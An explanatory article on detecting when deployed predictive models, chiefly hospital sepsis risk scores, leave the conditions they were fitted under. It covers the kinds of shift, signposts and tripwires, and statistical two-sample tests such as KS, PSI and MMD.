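# Detecting when a predictive model has left the conditions it was fitted under

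## What it means for a model to leave the conditions it was fitted under

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown from things already measured. A hospital might use one to estimate a patient's chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from their age, pulse and blood tests. Analysts fit the rule by adjusting its numerical weights until its estimates match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible, and then they apply it to new patients. The weights summarise relations that held in the old data, but those relations may change. A model's *regime* is the set of conditions under which the relations it learned hold well enough for its use.

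It seems common for models to leave the conditions they were fitted under. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in tissue diagnosis, reports that Vela and colleagues examined 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields and found that performance declined in 91% of them. The review warns against reading that figure as the share of medical tools whose performance will decline.

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to score 500 patients a day. Under normal conditions, the model scores 10% of them wrongly, or about 50 patients a day. Staff can establish the true outcome, or label, for only 100 of the 500, whom they pick at random, so they normally find about ten errors a day.

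### Why the failure is silent

Nothing in a risk score's formula marks the limits of the conditions it was fitted under. Logistic regression, a common form of risk score, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. It can do this with any numbers. Suppose a new laboratory system starts sending creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. The recorded value becomes about 88 times larger, but the formula still returns an ordinary-looking probability.

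As Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton point out in *Failing Loudly* (2018), machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, whereas a conventional program that receives an input of the wrong type usually fails to compile or raises a warning when it runs. A wrong risk score has the same type and range as a right one, so an ordinary software check won't catch it.

A model can remain confident after it has left the conditions it was fitted under, so its stated confidence is an unreliable warning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) reported from their own work that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones and often gave high confidence to their mistakes. More recent models have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, using a rule that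 withholds low-confidence answers. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, yet the rule withheld almost no answers. Two standard remedies, rescaling the confidences and averaging several models, could not counteract the decline.

An image classifier represents each picture internally as a list of numbers (768 in the model ViT-B/16), then reduces the list to one confidence figure. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) notes that small changes along 767 of those 768 dimensions don't affect the usual confidence figure. The same is true of any single smooth score.

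### Three ways the data can change

Write X for everything the model reads about a patient and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two in the training data. Let Q(X,Y) be the same thing for the patients the model meets in use. Distribution shift is any difference between them: P(X,Y) ≠ Q(X,Y). A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

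P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y),

where P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the measurements, and P(X|Y) the probability of the measurements given the outcome. The usual kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same: P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X). For example, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a hospital where planned operations became rarer and patients arrived sicker during the first wave. After the second wave, the figures had almost returned to their earlier levels, but anaesthetists, who had begun to record their grading of patients' health more carefully, kept doing so.

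The effect of covariate shift on accuracy depends on which kinds of patients become more common. Suppose the model errs on 5% of patients under seventy and 20% of older ones, and a third of patients are older. The overall error rate is then 10%. If the older group grows to two thirds, the error rate rises to 15%, though the model does no worse on any given patient. If the older group shrinks to a sixth, the rate falls to 7.5%.

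In **label shift** the outcomes change in frequency while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, so P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) but P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of influenza, which becomes more frequent every winter. Patients with flu look much the same in January as in June, but there are more of them in January. We can calculate how far off the model's scores will be with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new information. If the base rate of a disease doubles from 10% to 20%, the odds before any test rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. A patient whom the model scores at 20% has odds of 1:4, and multiplying these by 2.25 gives a true risk of 36%.

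**Concept drift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X), so that the same measurements imply different outcome probabilities. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis-alerting model from Epic Systems in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Covid-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a fever that once suggested a bacterial infection was now quite likely to come from a virus. A model can also cause drift. Dolin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which extra care keeps high-risk patients from returning to hospital, which makes such patients look low-risk in later data.

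These kinds of shift are less distinct than their formulas suggest. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as the jump from 20% to 36% shows, but by a factor one can calculate. Concept drift changes P(Y|X) in an unknown way, which is why *Shift Happens* (2021) calls it hard to adapt to. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the definitions of covariate and label shift can overlap, because the definition of covariate shift does not restrict how P(Y) behaves. Some writers, including Dolin and colleagues, reserve the term concept drift for cases where P(X) stays the same, which would exclude the Michigan case because its patients had changed too.

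The hospital sees the inputs of all 500 patients at once, so it can notice a change in P(X) the same day. If only P(Y|X) changes, the inputs don't show it, and the hospital has to rely on the 100 checked outcomes. The two changes also differ in how they can be repaired. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when they can meet a precision target. After a label shift had cut precision to 0.753, exact reweighting restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of cases. After a change in P(Y|X) of 10% severity, the system answered no cases once it was recalibrated on fresh labels.

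### Changed, worse, and what to do about it

Sepsis alerts became more frequent per patient when Covid-19 arrived partly because hospitals had fewer patients, though the Michigan episode is often described as a model breaking down. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports alert counts from Michigan and elsewhere. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first Covid-19 case, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery. Had the number of daily alerts stayed at 953, this fall alone would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the rise came from an increase in daily alerts to 1,363.

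Something had certainly changed, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study doesn't show whether it had become worse. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. This was defensible whether or not the model had become worse, because staff in an overloaded ward can act on only a limited number of alerts, even accurate ones.

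A monitor may thus show whether anything has changed, whether the model has become worse, or what should be done. Dolin and colleagues treat the first two as separate statistical tests. The first checks whether P and Q differ at all. The second checks whether a performance score M, such as accuracy, has dropped by more than a tolerance τ (M(before) − M(after) > τ). A *harmful shift* is one that raises the model's error above a tolerance fixed in advance.

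The tolerance matters because enough data will almost always reveal some change. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, observes that a large enough sample makes it possible to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which is too small to be worth correcting. Even a larger, well-measured decline can be hard to judge. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model fitted on patients from 2008–2010 to intensive-care patients from 2017–2019. Per hundred patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and wrongly flagged seven more of the 89 without it than it had on patients from the original period. Whether that is harmful depends on the consequences of a missed case and a needless work-up, which no test for change measures.

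Evidence on the second question also tends to arrive late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that labels are often delayed or missing, so practitioners monitor the inputs instead, and that a shift in the inputs does not show how it affects the model. The shift also does not show how to respond. For example, a rise in recorded creatinine could come from sicker patients or from a change in the laboratory's units. If the units changed, the remedy is to repair the data feed, and retraining the model would be a mistake.

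Few organisations seem to have settled the third question beforehand. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hospitals do somewhat more on their own. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their tools in 2024, though most of those did so without continuous drift detection. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, was still urging buyers to decide how they would detect failures and who could take a device offline.

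### False alarms, missed changes and delay

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and a *missed change* is a change that no alarm follows. The *detection delay* is the time between a change and its alarm, measured in observations or days. Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed changes and lengthen the delay, because the daily error count varies by chance even while the model is sound.

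Suppose the hospital raises an alarm on any day when 16 or more of the 100 checked scores are wrong. If the true error rate is still 10%, chance alone triggers an alarm about once in 25 days. (The mean number of observations before a false alarm is called the average run length, and here it is about 2,500.) If the error rate rises to 15%, the alarm comes after 2.3 days on average. Now suppose the staff raise the limit to 20 to reduce false alarms. These fall to about one in 500 days, but the average delay in detecting the rise to 15% grows to more than nine days, and the model makes about 25 extra errors on each of them. If the rise lasted only a week, it would go undetected 45% of the time, compared with 2% with the limit at 16.

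Checking more outcomes each day eases the trade-off. The standard deviation of the daily error share falls from 3 percentage points with 100 checks to 1.5 with 400, so a limit can be set closer to the normal level without being crossed by chance. But labels cost money, and detecting small changes takes many of them. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring detected only 11.3% of a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes. If each probe is one checked outcome, the hospital would need 20 days to collect that many and would have scored 10,000 patients by then.

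Factories faced this trade-off long before hospitals did. Walter Shewhart's 1931 book on the economic control of manufacturing quality and E. S. Page's 1954 paper on continuous inspection schemes dealt with production lines that drift out of adjustment, and Dolin and colleagues still cite both. Econometricians studied a related problem called a structural break, in which a relation estimated on one period of economic history may stop holding in the next. Heinrichs traces one line of online monitoring to work by Chu and colleagues in 1996 that used cumulative sums, which add up small deviations until they become noticeable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* stated the problem for machine learning in 2016. It described a model trained on one distribution and used on another, with few or no labels from the second. The model should often perform well there and should detect when it is performing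 badly. The paper suggested drawing on change detection and econometrics for tools. It also objected that the assumption of pure covariate shift is untestable. That is true where no outcomes come back, but a hospital that receives 100 labels a day can test the assumption slowly.

### Tripwires and predictions

A *tripwire* is a measured quantity with a threshold and a response that people agree on before the quantity crosses the threshold. *High Time for Pathology AI* doesn't use the term, but it similarly recommends that departments define warning and stop thresholds that trigger an investigation, a supervised update or, when safety is at stake, a suspension. The example hospital might agree that if 20 or more of the day's 100 checked scores prove wrong, the wards will stop using the scores that evening and the data team will look for the cause.

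A prediction such as "The error rate will reach 15% in the second week of January, when influenza fills the wards" gives a date and a mechanism, so the hospital could adjust its scores before the first patient arrives. But making that prediction requires a working model of influenza, which is also valid only under certain conditions. A tripwire on the error count requires no such model and will go off even for causes nobody thought of, provided they raise the count. However, some patients will already have had wrong scores when it goes off. Whether a hospital can wait for that warning depends largely on how quickly the response takes effect.

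Even a perfect signal of deviation leaves the problem of prediction unsolved, as *TrustMix* (2026) points out. The paper describes a method for relying less on a model as its inputs grow stranger. The method therefore needs an explicit fallback distribution, which carries a modelling assumption of its own. Similarly, if the hospital switches off its model, someone must still decide which of its 500 patients a day are at risk. The nurses or the older checklist that take over will also make errors. If their error rate is 18% and the model's is 15%, switching off the model makes things worse.

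## Listing what the model depends on and choosing what to watch

Before the hospital can set a tripwire, it has to decide what the tripwire will watch. One way to decide is to start from the conditions the model relies on. The data team writes down each condition and how it could fail. For each failure they choose a *signpost*, a quantity or event that would show it, and note its normal value. They also name the person who watches the signpost and record how late its data arrive. The example hospital's record might look like this:

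| Condition | How it could fail | Signpost (normal value) | Owner | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine arrives in milligrams per decilitre | A new laboratory system sends other units | Hourly median creatinine (about 1) | Data team | One hour |
| Blood tests read as they did in the training data | The laboratory adopts a new assay, or test method | The laboratory's change notices | Laboratory manager | None; notice comes weeks ahead |
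| About a third of patients are over seventy | Influenza spreads, or the hospital cancels planned surgery | Share of patients over seventy (33%) | Admissions office | Same day |
| Doctors order tests for the same reasons as before | A new sepsis guideline takes effect | Guideline committee's decisions; lactate tests per 100 patients (20) | Head of the sepsis team | None for decisions; same day for tests |
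| Fever usually points to a bacterial infection | A new virus spreads | Regional reports of viral infections | Infection-control nurse | About a week |
| The model scores about 10% of patients wrongly | Any of the above, or a cause nobody listed | Errors among the 100 checked scores (10) | Data team | Same evening |

The last row is there because no list of causes will be complete.

### Where the method comes from

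The record draws on assumption-based planning, a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Military planners had usually extrapolated current trends to a single most likely future, an approach that became hard to defend after the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts instead from the assumptions behind an existing plan. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly should it prove false, and vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it within the planning period.

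Planners list the important assumptions, pick out the vulnerable ones and define signposts for them. They then look for shaping actions, which usually aim to prevent a failure, and hedging actions, which prepare for one. The hospital could shape events by getting the laboratory to promise notice of any change in units, and it could hedge by keeping nurses practised in the older checklist. (Dewar and colleagues count a threshold as a kind of signpost. Later writers usually separate the two and call the threshold a trigger.)

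Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find. In a draft of Army doctrine, the RAND team identified 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated, such as the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective. Dewar and colleagues print a sample of the assumptions and consider only the unstated ones in it arguably important. The team found the assumptions by reading the documents and questioning their writers. To find plausible changes, they asked experts to imagine waking after thirty years' sleep and asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should do. A hospital could similarly ask its ward and laboratory staff what they would want to know, after a year away, before trusting the score again.

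There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they suggest testing it by whether planners find it useful.

Engineers of automated vehicles keep a similar list, called the *operational design domain*. Following an industry standard, BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the operating conditions a driving system or feature is designed for. These may include limits on weather, place, time of day and type of road. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks in its 2024 guidance for one list covering the whole system and a more detailed one for the machine-learning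 component. Developers use the detailed list to choose training data and to monitor data in operation.

Once the conditions are written down, someone still has to decide how to monitor them. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a standard for specifying the design domain, explicitly leaves monitoring out. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) describe one way to do it for a Renault model that judges photographs of welds. With Renault's staff, they picked the two conditions that affected the model most, the brightness and blur of the image. They varied both in test images to find where the model's performance fell sharply, and set the monitor's limits there.

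An independent laboratory then tried the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor caught 90% to 100% of the badly degraded ones, depending on the type of fault, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were for images with little or nothing wrong. In a factory where bad images are rarer than in the test, the share of false alarms would be higher. The test measured only whether the monitor recognised poor images, not how many wrong verdicts on welds it would have prevented.

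A design domain is easiest to monitor when its conditions, such as brightness, can be checked from the inputs. The hospital's fifth condition, that fever usually indicates a bacterial infection, is harder to monitor because you can't tell from the inputs when it fails.

### Early signposts and convincing ones

An event in the world may change the data that other systems send, then the model's inputs, then its outputs, and finally its error rate. Each step in this chain is a candidate signpost, and monitoring can start at either end.

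In *Symptom-based alerting for machine learning*, Weichbrodt (2023) argues for starting with the errors. Weichbrodt, an engineer who has run more than 30 models in live services, lists silent failures from that work. A fraud model began receiving a time field in milliseconds instead of seconds, which made every value a thousand times larger. A field used for filtering went from 80% filled to 20%. One team had not fixed the version of a software library and received a faulty release. Simple checks on the range of incoming values and the share of empty ones would probably have caught the first two failures without labels.

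Even so, Weichbrodt ranks errors against true outcomes first, the distribution of the model's outputs second and the distribution of its inputs third, because many changes in the inputs don't matter. A data scientist at a lending company told Weichbrodt that a new monitoring tool raised several alerts a week about changed inputs and the team had acted on none of them. Input data are still useful for finding the cause once the outputs look wrong. This ranking is based on one practitioner's experience.

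Errors, however, may be discovered late or never. Weichbrodt notes that a food-delivery service learns the true delivery time within about an hour and a parcel service within days, while a company that rejects a customer as a likely fraudster never finds out whether it was right. In such cases, the model's outputs are the next best thing to watch, because they are available immediately for every case and a change in them reflects input changes that affect the model's predictions.

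*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of signpost for the Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for floods and water shortages. *Environment signposts* track outside conditions, such as sea level, while *performance signposts* track whether a plan is meeting its aims, such as limiting flood damage. Environment signposts often signal change earlier because they are closer to its source and less subject to other influences. Performance signposts are noisier, but they may convince people more because they measure what the plan is meant to achieve.

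In the hospital example, a shift in patients' ages can be detected days before the resulting rise in errors. Suppose influenza raises the share of patients over seventy from a third to a half. If the model still errs on 5% of younger and 20% of older patients, its error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. Among 500 patients, the share of older ones has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a jump of 17 points is obvious on the first day. The expected number of errors in 100 checks rises by only 2.5, less than the standard deviation of 3, so with the alarm limit at 16 errors, the alarm would take five or six days on average. But a change in the age signpost implies a loss of accuracy only if the model still does worse on older patients, and the signpost might not move at all if a new virus changed what a fever means.

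*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) describes choosing a signpost, or variable to monitor, as a trade-off between relevance (how closely the signpost tracks the uncertainty that matters) and observability (how well the data reveal its true value). A planner concerned about once-in-a-century floods would have to wait far too long to see enough of them to measure a trend. The largest floods of ordinary years are less relevant but much easier to observe.

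The two approaches suit responses with different lead times, so they disagree less than they seem to. An engineer can often undo a faulty software release within hours, and so can wait for errors to appear. Haasnoot and colleagues discuss flood defences that may take 20 to 30 years to put in place. The error count may be enough warning if the hospital can switch off its score the same evening, but if it first has to train nurses for three weeks, it also needs an earlier signpost.

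Haasnoot and colleagues give five criteria for choosing:

- **Measurability:** someone can actually observe the signpost.
- **Timeliness:** it shows the change early enough to prepare and carry out a response.
- **Reliability:** it seldom gives a false alarm or misses a change.
- **Convincibility:** the people who have to act will believe it.
- **Institutional connectivity:** it feeds into a decision that some person or body has the authority to make.

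The hospital's error count does well on convincibility, but it is measurable only because the hospital pays for 100 checks a day. Regional virus reports are more timely, but a ward manager might reasonably refuse to abandon the score on that evidence alone. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend combining signposts, so that an early one can start the preparations and a more convincing one can justify the response. Their criteria come from policy research and from designing the Dutch system. The programme had not yet put that system into regular use when they wrote, so there is no record of alarms to support the criteria.

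Adding signposts helps only if they carry separate information. Raso and colleagues warn that two signposts that depend heavily on each other can give a false sense of confirmation. For example, the model computes its scores partly from creatinine, so a rise in median creatinine may by itself increase the share of high scores. The 100 checked outcomes provide better confirmation. Two causes can share a signpost if they require the same response.

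### Targets, baselines and owners

Many organisations seem to lack a record of this kind. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, collects difficulties reported by practitioners. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted agreement on how large a deviation from them should trigger a review. For checking whether a system still works as intended, Rao and colleagues found people less concerned with what to measure than with how to measure it, and missing or late labels were part of the difficulty.

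The evidence comes from three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks, which were kept as notes rather than recordings, into themes. The report gives the number of participants as more than 250, but its attendance figures of 33, 26 and 157 add up to 216. It concentrates on generative AI, which produces text or images. It is good evidence that practitioners meet these problems, but it can't show how common they are, especially with hospital risk scores.

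Staff need a baseline to interpret an error count. Suppose the hospital finds 14 errors in a day's 100 checks. If the model normally errs on 10% of patients, chance alone would produce at least 14 errors about one day in eight. If it normally errs on 5%, that would happen only about one day in 2,000. The record should therefore include the model's normal error rate from the first day of use.

Another participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The owner column should name that person. In the hospital's record, four of the six signposts belong to people outside the data team. Similarly, Dewar and colleagues noted that the Army's intelligence officers were often better placed than its doctrine writers to watch foreign technology. An owner outside the data team needs to know what to report and to whom, or the signpost won't be used in practice.

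### Changes that someone already knows about

Some departures need no detection because someone has planned them. The laboratory manager knows when the new assay starts, the guideline committee knows when its guideline takes effect, and the software supplier announces its releases. The hospital should log these changes and their dates in advance instead of relying on a statistical test to detect them.

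A test may be slow to detect even a simple change. Suppose the new assay reads creatinine 5% higher than the old one. If patients' values average 1.1 milligrams per decilitre with a standard deviation of 0.6, the daily mean of 500 patients has a standard deviation of about 0.027. The new assay raises that mean by 0.055, and chance produces a deviation at least that large about one day in 25. A monitor with a threshold high enough to avoid these false alarms could easily miss the change on its first day, whereas an email from the laboratory would have given the date weeks earlier.

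The log also helps explain alarms. If creatinine jumps on the morning of a software release, the data team knows where to look first. The log helps less when two changes start on the same day, so the hospital should stagger them where it can. The log contains only what people report. One of Weichbrodt's clients changed how its product worked without telling anyone, and people who had not logged in began using it. The hospital still needs the statistical checks to catch unreported changes like that.

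A change of policy can do more damage to a model than a change of equipment. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made an argument now called the Lucas critique: the relations economists estimate from past data partly reflect how people behaved under the policies of the time. When the policy changes, people adapt, and the old relations may no longer hold. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a government kept inflation high to exploit this, workers and firms would come to expect it and set wages accordingly, and the gain in employment would fade.

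It applies to the hospital because some of the model's inputs record doctors' decisions. Suppose 50 of the 500 daily patients have sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test, which can reveal a dangerous shortage of oxygen in the tissues, for the 100 patients who worry them most. Of those, 30 (30%) have sepsis, so the model learns to treat the order itself as a warning sign. Under a new guideline, doctors then start testing everyone with a fever or a fast pulse. They now test 300 patients, of whom 42 (14%) have sepsis, so an order is much weaker evidence of sepsis than before, even though the patients haven't changed.

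A monitor on the inputs would detect that tests had tripled, but not that their meaning had changed. The harm from a new policy depends on how much the model relies on people's decisions, so the record should mark which inputs reflect a decision (whether a doctor ordered the test) and which reflect the patient's body (what the test found). When the guideline changes, the team can check the decision inputs first, using only outcomes from after the logged date. The 100 daily checks would include about 60 tested patients, usually enough to tell a sepsis rate of 14% from one of 30% on the first day.

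## Comparing a batch of new data with the training data

The hospital can look for changes that nobody has logged by comparing a batch of recent patients' data with *reference data*, a sample that represents normal conditions. The comparison doesn't require outcomes, so it can use all 500 patients a day.

Two samples differ a little even when they come from the same population. A *two-sample test* assesses whether chance could easily explain the difference. Its *null hypothesis* is that both samples come from the same distribution (P = Q). The analyst reduces the difference to one number, the *test statistic*, and calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a limit fixed in advance, usually 5%, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

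Suppose 30% of the reference patients are over 65, compared with 40% of a new batch of 1,000 patients. If the true share were still 30%, the share in batches of this size would vary with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. The rise of 10 points is 6.9 standard deviations. A rise this large would occur by chance in fewer than one batch in a billion, so the hospital can be confident that its patients have changed.

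Rejecting the hypothesis of no change does not show how large the change is, what caused it or whether the model now does worse. The p-value is not the probability that nothing has changed, because its calculation assumes that nothing has. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If one patient returns five times in a week and the hospital counts the visits as five patients, the p-value will be too small.

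When a batch is small, failure to reject is weak evidence that the data haven't changed. In a batch of 20, the same rise from 30% to 40% gives a z of only about 1. With a limit of 5%, about one unchanged batch in twenty causes a false alarm, so a hospital that tests a batch every day would get one about every 20 days.

### Why two common rules disagree

Banks check their credit models in a similar way, because it can take a year to find out whether a new customer defaults. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the measure that banks use most, the *population stability index* (PSI). The analyst divides customers into groups and compares each group's old share q with its new share p:

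PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q).

For the hospital's two age groups, the PSI is 0.10 × ln(0.40/0.30) + (−0.10) × ln(0.60/0.70), or about 0.044. By a common rule, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The shift in age therefore counts as no substantial change, although z is 6.9. The share of older patients would have to pass 45% before the PSI reached 0.1.

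The rules disagree because the PSI depends only on the shares, while z also depends on the number of patients. We can write z as γ√n, where n is the batch size and γ = |p − q| / √(q(1 − q)) is the *effect size*, the difference measured in standard deviations of a single case. Here γ is 0.218 and √1,000 is 31.6. A batch four times as large with the same shares would double z and leave the PSI unchanged.

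So any difference, however trivial, becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. A rise from 30% to 31% among 100,000 patients also gives a z of 6.9, but a PSI of only 0.0005. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers goes from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The p-value is 0.15%, but few bankers would consider the population unstable because of such a small change.

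The PSI can also serve as a significance test. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) points out that the index, rescaled by the two sample sizes, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, the standard distribution for sums of squared chance deviations. If the reference sample is very large, the rescaled value is n × PSI, where n is the size of the new batch. How often chance alone pushes the PSI above the customary level of 0.1 therefore depends on the number of patients and groups. With two groups and 1,000 patients, chance pushes the PSI above 0.004 only one time in twenty, so 0.1 is about 26 times higher than a significance test would require. With two groups and 38 patients, chance pushes it above 0.1 about one time in twenty, and with ten groups the same happens even at 169 patients.

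du Pisanie and colleagues suggest averaging the effect sizes over the groups and treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant. By that rule the hospital's 0.218 would raise an alarm, while the more usual cut-off for effect sizes, 0.3, would not. All of these levels are conventions. It seems sensible to use the p-value to rule out chance and the effect size to rule out triviality, with a cut-off based on how much worse the model does on older patients.

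### Four ways to compare whole records

A risk model may read 40 measurements per patient, and any of them could change. The simplest approach tests each one separately with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test*. For every value v, the analyst finds the share of old patients at or below v, F_old(v), and the same share among new patients, F_new(v). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

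D = max |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|.

If 60% of the old patients but only 50% of the new ones have a creatinine of 1.0 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other creatinine level, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D is 0.10. With 1,000 patients in each sample, chance produces a gap above 0.061 only 5% of the time.

Forty such tests would raise at least one false alarm in 87% of unchanged batches if the measurements were independent. The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by dividing the limit by the number of tests. A test then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which requires a gap above 0.086.

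The correction reduces *power*, the probability of detecting a real change. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 35% in a batch of 1,000, a single test would detect the change 92% of the time. The same test would detect it 59% of the time as one of 40 corrected tests, and only 28% of the time as one of 1,000. Testing each number in even a small colour photograph would require thousands of tests.

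Testing each measurement separately also misses changes in how measurements combine. Suppose 20% of patients have a fever and 20% have low blood pressure. If these used to be the same patients and are now different ones, neither percentage changes. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, compared methods on five families of artificial data in which only the relation between inputs and outcome changed. The PSI missed the change in four families, and corrected KS tests missed it in two. Four methods that mix or compare the columns jointly detected it in all five. But the columns included the true outcome, which the hospital has for only 100 patients a day.

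*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole records at once. It uses a *kernel*, a formula for the similarity of two records. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the records and σ sets the scale. The similarity is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones. The analyst averages it over pairs of old patients, over pairs of new patients and over mixed pairs:

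MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 · mean k(old, new).

If nothing has changed, patients in the training data resemble new patients about as much as they resemble each other, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 among the training patients, 0.52 among the new patients and 0.46 between the two groups. Then MMD² is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.10. To test whether chance could explain this, the analyst pools all the patients, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and computes MMD² again. If 3 of 999 such shuffles give 0.10 or more, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(1 + 999), or 0.4%.

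Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data. It loses power as variables are added, because chance differences in the unchanged variables add noise to the distances between data points. The number of pairs of points to compare also grows with the square of the sample size, though approximations exist for large datasets.

Another method trains a *domain classifier*, a model that tells old cases from new ones. The analyst splits both samples in half, trains the classifier on one half of each and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than guessing. With 1,000 test cases, half of them old, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so an accuracy of 55% is strong evidence of a change. The drawback is that the analyst must train a new classifier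 for each batch.

*Black-box shift detection* tests the outputs of the model that the hospital already uses. The model reduces a photograph of thousands of numbers to ten class probabilities, or a patient's record to one risk score, so the Bonferroni correction takes away little or no statistical power. Lipton and others had shown that this works under label shift if the model's errors follow a suitable pattern, because the distribution of the inputs then changes exactly when the distribution of the outputs does. Under other shifts there is no such guarantee, and the test misses any change that doesn't affect the model's scores.

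### Which method detects the most

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods in *Failing Loudly*. They used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), and simulated ten shifts:

- Gaussian noise, at three strengths
- rotation, shifting and zooming, at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to mislead a model
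- removal of some or all images of one class
- removal of one class combined with altered images
- only images of one class, some of them altered

For most shifts, they affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images at a limit of 5% and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. They ran the KS and MMD tests on raw pixels and on shorter descriptions of each image. One description came from an untrained *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (32 here). The table gives the share of simulated shifts that the main methods detected.

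| What the test compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities, KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Model's predicted classes, chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | Not run |

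Black-box detection with class probabilities performed best. With 1,000 images it was 9 points ahead of the best MMD test, but with 10,000 its lead over the best other KS test had shrunk to 2 points. Much of the advantage was lost when only the predicted classes were used and their counts were compared with a chi-squared test. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction.

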